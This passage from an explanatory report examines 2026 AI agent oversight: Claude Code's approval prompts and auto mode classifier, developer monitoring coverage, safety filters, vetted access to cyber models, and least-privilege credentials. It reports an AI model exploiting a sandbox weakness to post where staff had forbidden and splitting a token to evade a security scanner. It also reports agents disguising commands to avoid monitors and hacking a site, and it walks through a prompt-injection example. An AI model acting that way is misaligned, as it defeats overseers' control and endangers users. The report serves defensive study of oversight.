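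The figure for plans is more informative. Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing anything, and users rejected 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But the two figures measure somewhat different things, because people who reject a plan can tell Claude what to change, according to Anthropic's user guide *Choose a permission mode*. Many of them may have just wanted a different design. Even so, users were willing to read and object when the agent asked about the whole job.

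Users often wrote rules that removed most of the protection. A narrow rule might let the agent run one set of tests without asking, while a broad one might let it run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic found that 5 per cent allowed any command and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

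People also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. In the usage study, which covered late 2025 and early 2026, newer users let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised how small the increase was. Anthropic's interpretation is also weaker as far as safety is concerned, because people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17 per cent).

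Approval prompts take far more of a person's time than a login code. Anthropic says that programmers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 100 prompts a day and an assumed five seconds each, a programmer would spend about 35 hours on them over 250 working days. A daily login code takes about two hours a year. The agent also does nothing while it waits for approval, and if the programmer is away, this delay may waste more time than answering the prompts.

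Approval prompts were on by default, unlike two-step login, which failed to spread mainly because people had to switch it on. Many people still switched the prompts off or stopped reading them. A website can check whether a login code is correct, but Claude Code can't check whether someone has read a command before approving it. A company that required approval for every action could therefore report complete coverage and still get very little protection.

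### How the automated check works

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Claude Code allows low-risk actions without a check. These include reading files and editing code inside the project folder, where the programmer can review and undo changes.
2. Most other actions, such as commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. It gives a one-word answer, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
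3. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might plant instructions, and has added a separate scan that checks that content for such instructions before the agent reads it.

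The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request.

Careful reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, and a fast filter that blocks every uncertain action would repeatedly stop harmless work. Using both reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. The table applies these rates to a session with 200 harmless actions that need checking.

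| | False-positive rate | Wrongly blocked out of 200 | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 17 | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 0.8 | 17% |

With the fast filter alone, Claude Code would wrongly block about one action in twelve, and many sessions of this length would approach or pass the limit of 20 blocks. With both stages, it would wrongly block about four actions in every five sessions. If these errors happen independently, 45 per cent of sessions would have no wrong blocks. A wrong block also disrupts the user less than a prompt does, since Claude usually finds another way to continue and the user may not notice.

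The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the full process missed 17 per cent of real dangerous actions, or about nine of 52. These were actions Claude had tried to take that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

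Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

The experience of Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool with a similar check, shows why false positives matter. Cursor says that some enterprise customers previously had about 40 per cent of actions blocked. With its check, about 7 per cent of chats were interrupted at least once. The first figure counts actions and the second counts chats, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement.

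*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May had included a block at Gusto, a software company that uses Claude Code. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, mistakes alone would produce a block in 10 per cent of sessions if each had about 26 checked actions. The figure is better evidence that blocks are uncommon than that they are correct.

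### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The miss rate means little without knowing how often people miss the same things. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

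The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
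| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, so the two tended to miss the same ones. The testers would therefore have added little to auto mode, whereas a second login step stops attacks that a password cannot.

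The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Real users reject 3 per cent of ordinary prompts. The two groups differ, but by that stage the testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than real users are to refuse an ordinary one. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

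This decline is the best evidence for approval fatigue because, unlike the 97 per cent approval rate, it is hard to explain any other way. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt early or late at random. If it did not, testers who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster and reading less.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells models designed to work for hours without stopping. It has published the totals but not the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands were ones the classifier handles well.

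The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not hurt them, and they may have wanted to finish. A programmer whose own files are at stake would probably look more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Nobody has measured either effect. To close the gap, though, programmers would have to be more than six times as good as the testers at spotting danger, which seems unlikely for people who approve 97 per cent of prompts.

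The experiment measured only whether the classifier blocked harmful actions, so one that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The 89 per cent is impressive only if auto mode also lets harmless work continue. The best evidence on that is still the 0.4 per cent figure from March, which came from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version of the classifier.

Anthropic examined customer sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only those from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

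This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because it depends on which sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each involved serious harm. If the monitoring flagged all of these, but flagged 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions involving serious harm would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic has not published the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode.

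Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. A mistake there can do serious harm even if he reviews each action carefully, and the mistake would count against manual approval.

Two outside groups also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of the attacks, which makes the overall figure look better. But in a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

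Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models in auto mode. With all the prompts and checks switched off, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts. The result therefore shows less about auto mode than it seems to, because the models resisted nearly every attempt without it.

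There is strong evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous actions than people who click through prompts. None of these studies compared it with programmers who carefully review a few important actions.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode less than five months after introducing it as an option, though large organisations had to wait longer.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
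|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as a preview on its Team plan |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes available to all Claude Code users |
| 7 August | Anthropic stops charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the check |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that auto mode will be the default in most Claude apps on those three plans from the following week |

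Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed on 14 August that the new default had taken effect. With this change, Anthropic removed a step for the user and argued that users would be safer without it. Default changes in login security, such as Google's, have usually added a step.

The end of the charge in August removed another reason to avoid the check. Each check uses tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use. Auto mode users previously paid for these extra tokens, a charge they could avoid by switching off all protection. Each check still delays the action briefly.

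In August, Anthropic kept manual approval as the default for enterprise and pay-per-use customers, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to switch them to auto mode within about a month and to stop charging them for the check. In late September, its user guide still listed manual approval as their starting mode and said the checks counted towards their usage. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan by 23 November. In early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the standard starting mode on every plan for sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, in newer versions of the software.

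Auto mode is optional. Users can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and administrators can set a different default or disable auto mode for everyone. People who had already chosen another starting mode, including those who had chosen to skip every prompt, could keep it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. The 25 per cent figure dates from before the change, so it does not show how many of the people who skipped every prompt have since moved to auto mode.

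For users who switched, auto mode can be stricter than their old settings. It ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, and sends the commands those rules would have allowed to the classifier. Someone who had used such a rule to avoid prompts therefore gets fewer interruptions and more checking. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

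Some users have kept manual approval for a few kinds of action. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews comments on colleagues' work before Claude sends them. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A person who sees only a few such requests a day has more time to read each one and is less likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. By the fiftieth, the testers were approving about 95 per cent of the dangerous commands.

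## Monitoring of AI systems by their developers

Auto mode protects the files and accounts of the person running the agent. Developers also monitor AI systems on their own behalf, to catch customers who misuse a public model and to check whether their own agents are doing things nobody asked for. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its own agents several times during 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

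### What a monitor reads, and when

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its messages, its chain of thought, or the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word. Actions are the most direct evidence, but they don't always show what an agent is trying to achieve. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, explain that the company also reads the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and that this may help show a model's goals. Auto mode's classifier doesn't use the agent's explanations, which are less useful for its main job of checking what the user authorised.

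A monitor that checks each action before it happens can stop a harmful one, but the agent has to wait for every check. If a check takes two seconds, 200 actions take nearly seven minutes longer. A monitor that runs alongside the agent causes no delay unless it pauses the session, though by then the agent may already have done some damage. A review after the session can only help to prevent a repeat, and the developer has to keep a record of the session.

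The computing cost depends heavily on how often the monitor rereads that record. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. A monitor that reads the record once, at the end, processes 200,000 tokens. One that rereads everything so far after every action processes:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens

That is about 100 times as many. Rereading after every 20 actions takes 1.1 million. Developers can reduce the compute needed by reusing earlier computation, or by using a lightweight filter to choose which records to read in full.

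People then have to review what the monitor flags. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 sessions and the company runs 100,000 sessions a day, staff have 100 false alarms to review. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day.

Monitoring a company's own agents raises less of a privacy problem than monitoring customers' conversations, which may contain medical details or trade secrets. When OpenAI used customer conversations to test GPT-5.4 Thinking before its release, it first removed identifying details, in line with its privacy policy. A developer that has promised to delete conversations immediately can still filter them as they happen, but cannot investigate them later.

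### OpenAI's monitoring in 2026

In March, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models. The monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that OpenAI ran the monitor at maximum reasoning effort. Less than 0.1 per cent of coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local set-ups.

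The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had not yet detected sabotage or scheming. A model that monitors copies of itself may miss the same problems they do, or even deliberately hide their misbehavior. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged the risk and said that the company also ran other monitors, including older models, on each record. This makes a shared failure less likely, but OpenAI has to pay for each additional check.

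OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a more serious problem. The company had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them there. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two to keep the scanner from recognising it. The model stated in its reasoning that it was evading the scanner.

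OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, which appeared only in use. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but gives no percentages. OpenAI deliberately made the first version interrupt people too readily and has been tuning it since. Staff had regained access to the model several weeks before the announcement.

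The pause reduced OpenAI's own productivity. The newsletter thezvi quoted an employee who wrote that the company had sacrificed "internal acceleration" by taking down "a well loved system". The newsletter praised the pause but objected that the new monitor mostly catches the model's attempts and does little to reduce its tendency to make them. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, which partly answers the objection.

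A larger failure became public the next day. OpenAI's agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, covers the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was moving computing power to monitoring. The pause affected its next model, Astra, and a larger training run for a later model remained on hold. In an interview quoted by thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that a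 central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reported that agents could have evaded OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and that the system did not then cover training runs. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two evaluators' organisations have not checked this.

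A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a broader system. It covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Small classifiers called probes check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to a second model. The remaining cases can then go to an investigative agent, then to a further automated investigation, and finally to a person. The more resource-intensive steps therefore handle only a small part of the traffic.

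### How coverage depends on the denominator

In March, OpenAI claimed that its monitoring covered more than 99.9 per cent of traffic, counting only internal coding traffic. METR's later estimates used several denominators. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains that most of these denominators count "eligible" traffic, meaning traffic that OpenAI intended to send to a monitor. Errors or overload could still prevent the monitor from reading some of it.

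| What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|
| Internal coding traffic, as OpenAI described it in March | Over 99.9% covered |
| Traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company | 99.2% eligible |
| The same traffic from May to July, after subtracting a known gap | About 89% monitored |
| Agent traffic from the strongest models through one main interface | 75–94% eligible |
| Reinforcement learning runs when METR's review began | None |

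The 89 per cent figure combines two of METR's estimates. The monitor skipped the moments when an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which probably left about 10 per cent of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored. Reducing METR's other estimate, 99.2 per cent, by a tenth gives about 89 per cent. METR was very uncertain about the 10 per cent because OpenAI had not logged the necessary data. The gap dates from after March, so it does not prove that OpenAI's earlier figure was wrong.

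The range of 75 to 94 per cent leaves out agents on OpenAI's internal research service, because METR could not tell how much traffic that service carried. Leaving out a large category can greatly change the result. If a company monitored 94 per cent of its ordinary agent traffic but none of an equal amount of traffic from training runs, its total coverage would be 47 per cent.

Eligibility for monitoring is like the share of a website's users who are offered two-step login, which is a poor measure of how many logins involve a code. A useful figure for monitoring coverage would show which systems it includes, how much of their activity the monitor read, and whether the monitor read it in time to intervene.

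### What filters on public models cost

Developers also run monitors on models that anyone can use, where the cost applies to every request. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its "constitutional classifiers", which are filters that block attempts to get dangerous information from a model, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

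An early prototype of Anthropic's classifier system resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a more practical version, which cut the success rate of artificially generated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that examines the question and answer together. A probe that needs little computing power first checks the model's internal activity, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier.

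| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra cost on $100 million of computing | $23.7 million | About $1 million |
| Wrong refusals per million harmless requests | 3,800 | 500 |

The newer version adds about one twenty-fourth as much computing as the 2025 version. Anthropic also reports a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to an intermediate design that needed more computing than the 2025 version. The refusal rates are only roughly comparable, because the 0.38 per cent is an increase over the same model without filters, while the 0.05 per cent is the share of real traffic that the new system refused. The 0.38 per cent increase was also too small to distinguish from chance in Anthropic's sample.

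Much of the saving in computation comes from checking in two stages, as auto mode does. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of the necessary calculation in producing its answer.

A 24 per cent increase in computing is a strong reason for a developer to leave a filter off, especially if its competitors do. A 1 per cent increase is a much weaker reason. Filters still refuse some harmless requests, and these refusals are probably concentrated in fields such as biology and chemistry, so people working in those fields may face a much higher rate than the average of 0.05 per cent.

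### Translating a model's internal activity

A probe gives a score but no explanation. Anthropic is also developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text that a person or another model can read. These tools could help when a model's stated reasoning leaves out what the model is doing. This concern is more pressing now because GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

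Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that such translation was proving tractable and was already the basis of monitors the company runs in production. But his team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can be wrong or incomplete, and nobody has a complete account of a model's workings to check it against. Anthropic has put these monitors into use before they are fully dependable, whereas for two decades most websites and users neglected login methods that were known to work. Using the monitors this early is reasonable as long as other safeguards don't rely on them.

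### What other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute also compared how companies monitor and control the AI systems they use internally. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's summer incidents.

| Company | Internal monitoring disclosed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A monitor running on all standard internal coding agents |
| Anthropic | A promise to log all critical AI development work and have AI analyse the logs, tied to a capability threshold |
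| Google DeepMind | Extra safeguards, such as reading the chain of thought, if a risk assessment finds them necessary |
| Meta | Reports on the risks of internal use, based partly on monitoring |
| Z.ai | No public plan, but says it logs and analyses all internal use |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public plan |

These entries are a better guide to what companies have published than to what they do. Anthropic's entry is mostly a promise, but the company already had working monitors, some of which METR (2026) tested in March. METR found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Z.ai has no public plan, but it told the institute that it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and monitors outputs live. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested these claims.

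The four companies at the bottom of the table are the only ones that did not answer the institute's survey. Outsiders cannot tell which of them, if any, have monitors they have never described.

### Why the gaps exist

The smallest gap, the 0.1 per cent of coding traffic that OpenAI left unmonitored in March, comes from unusual set-ups. If an engineer runs an agent through home-made software, the agent's record may never reach the monitoring system, and each such set-up has to be connected separately. Employers had a similar problem with old programs that could not handle two-step login.

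Cost is the most likely explanation for the unmonitored training runs, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. Reinforcement learning produces enormous amounts of text, and the company had to take computing power from other work to expand its monitoring. Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation, because Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told METR it had monitored some training between March and June. Another concern is that a model punished for what a monitor finds may learn to hide it, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that developers should be careful about this kind of training. That is a reason to avoid such punishment, but a developer can still read the record.

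The 10 per cent gap in Codex monitoring was an ordinary engineering mistake, not a result of any of these frictions. OpenAI's staff had noticed it before the outside review and fixed it while the review was under way. Promises to customers don't explain the internal gaps, since those agents were working for OpenAI. Privacy more plausibly limits how thoroughly a developer can investigate what customers do.

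The lack of a requirement probably matters most for the companies that have published nothing. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but a company can do this without monitoring any particular share of its agents. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

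Even at OpenAI, the cause of the wider coverage is unclear. The Hugging Face hack became public on 21 July, the day METR's review began, and OpenAI was already changing its monitoring by then. The company may have acted because of the hack, the review, its own earlier plans or all three.

Published figures would make it easier to see which companies have expanded their monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how well they oversee their agents' actions, and includes a first set of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators track these measurements from inside the company. To make their results comparable, developers would have to agree on which agents to count and whether to include training runs.

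## Limits on who may use a model and what an agent may reach

Monitoring can detect misuse only once someone has started it. Access controls are meant to prevent it by limiting either who can use a capability or which systems an agent can reach. Anthropic and OpenAI set strict limits on users during 2026. Limits on agents depend on many separate developers and tool operators, whose progress is much harder to measure.

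### One model with two sets of restrictions

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that finding a security flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. A developer therefore can't easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Tiered release is a compromise that gives everyone a restricted version and loosens the restrictions for people who pass a check.

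Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same starting price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable, while Mythos is only for vetted security teams and life scientists. When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity question, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A harmless question flagged by mistake therefore often gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

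On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so the safeguards had little effect on the average score. Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores for cybersecurity, where the gap is probably much larger.

Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the restrictions on some general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests under each option, such as getting around a login or linking several flaws into one attack.

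| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The Blue tier made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses many of these requests even when OpenAI removes the filters around it. The test is a poor guide to Blue's value, since OpenAI intends it for more routine defence. The test also measured whether a model responded, not whether the answer worked. But it does show how much the restrictions withhold from honest testers, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

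OpenAI has since set a stricter limit for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released in November to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Even organisations with Red access need separate approval to use it. For Blue users, OpenAI loosens the restrictions on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra.

These restrictions apply by default, unlike two-step login, which protected only the people who turned it on. The developer therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt them, but they inconvenience legitimate users who need an exemption.

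### How to get approved

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers in early December 2026:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
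| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

An individual applying for Defense access signs in to a web portal, shows a government photo ID, describes their security work and accepts the terms. They may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it has certain security measures. The Red Team tier requires more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent report, statement of work or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government.

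In an October version of the same guide, Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. By December it had shortened the target for Defense and lengthened it for Red Team, where it attributed delays to high demand. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

Both companies also require strong authentication. A criminal who phished an approved tester's account would get a model that writes exploits, and most of the harm would fall on strangers. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant MFA for its two upper tiers and will extend the rule to Defense on 15 December. OpenAI requires individual applicants to own a physical security key and does not accept a synced passkey instead. It also disables password login and the usual email recovery on their accounts, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in. Syncing was meant to prevent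 such lockouts, but OpenAI accepts the risk in return for more security.

Vetting a customer does not prevent the customer's agent from doing something nobody asked for. OpenAI says models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from both misuse and misalignment. Yet it required individuals to use security keys while only "strongly encouraging" customers to turn on automatic review of their agents' riskier actions.

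Anthropic had given about 200 groups access to its restricted model by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The two totals are not comparable, because OpenAI's includes its lower tier and one company may have several workspaces. Both count approvals rather than use. With both companies, an administrator often has to switch on access after approval, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user then has to turn on a setting that is off by default.

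### Complaints from legitimate users

Some apparently legitimate users have been refused access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher wrote that he had passed the identity check but OpenAI still told him his account was unverified or ineligible. He said Anthropic had approved him immediately. A teammate got into OpenAI's programme after trying several devices, which suggests a software fault. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

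In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user says OpenAI had approved him, but he lost access when his paid plan lapsed and got stuck at the identity check when he tried to return. A third, in *Cyber blocks*, kept running into Anthropic's safeguards while using Claude inside Cursor. Anthropic told him to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no way for him to apply and planned to offer one to enterprise customers first.

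Approval can also be fast. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved within three hours. According to the newsletter, published research and a link to a known organisation seem to help, so a capable newcomer with neither may find approval harder to get.

These cases show how the process can fail but not how often. People rarely write to a forum about an application that went smoothly, and companies may have had good reason to refuse some of those who complain. Estimating the rate of wrongful refusals would require knowing how many applicants each company turned away and independently checking a sample of them.

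A refusal may also be deliberate. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers whether somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they can exclude an honest security team because of its country or its clients.

Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work. By default, approved users can use their access only on their own organisation's systems, and a security firm needs further approval for each service it sells. These limits matter for small businesses, which often hire a security firm because they have no security staff.

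### An assistant that can read a calendar but not send mail

Agents need limits as well, even when the person using them is trustworthy. Least privilege is the long-established principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Suppose that Maria wants an AI assistant to tell her when she is free. If she gives it her password, it can do anything in her account. A delegated credential lets her share much less:

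1. Maria logs in to her email and calendar provider herself and approves one permission, to read the calendar.
2. The provider gives the assistant an access token, a string of characters that expires after an hour and covers only that permission.
3. The assistant sends this token with each request, and the provider checks that it covers the request before carrying it out.

A stranger then sends Maria a meeting invitation containing a hidden instruction to email her appointments to him. The assistant reads the invitation and follows the instruction, but the provider rejects the email because the token does not cover sending mail. The protection works even though nobody notices the attack, and Maria does not have to answer an approval prompt. If the assistant had used her password, the email would have gone out.

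Specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as one form of the problem in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system should check permission each time an agent uses a tool, instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start.

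The check becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should only shrink as it passes down the chain. Each agent would then have only the permissions that everyone before it also had. Suppose that Maria's assistant calls a scheduling agent that has its own permission to read calendars and send mail:

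| Who | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Maria | Read calendar, change calendar, read mail, send mail |
| Her assistant | Read calendar |
| The scheduling agent | Read calendar, send mail |
| **Shared by all three** | **Read calendar** |

Under Tallam's rule, the scheduling agent cannot send mail while working for Maria's assistant. But according to Tallam, existing authorisation software typically checks only the most recent caller's permissions. Here that caller is the scheduling agent, so the software would let the email through.

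Least privilege also does little against harmful combinations of permitted actions. If Maria later allows her assistant to send mail, it will have permission to read her calendar and to email a stranger. To stop it from doing one after the other, the software has to keep a record of what the assistant has already read, but most authorisation software today checks each request separately. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

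### Who pays for narrow permissions

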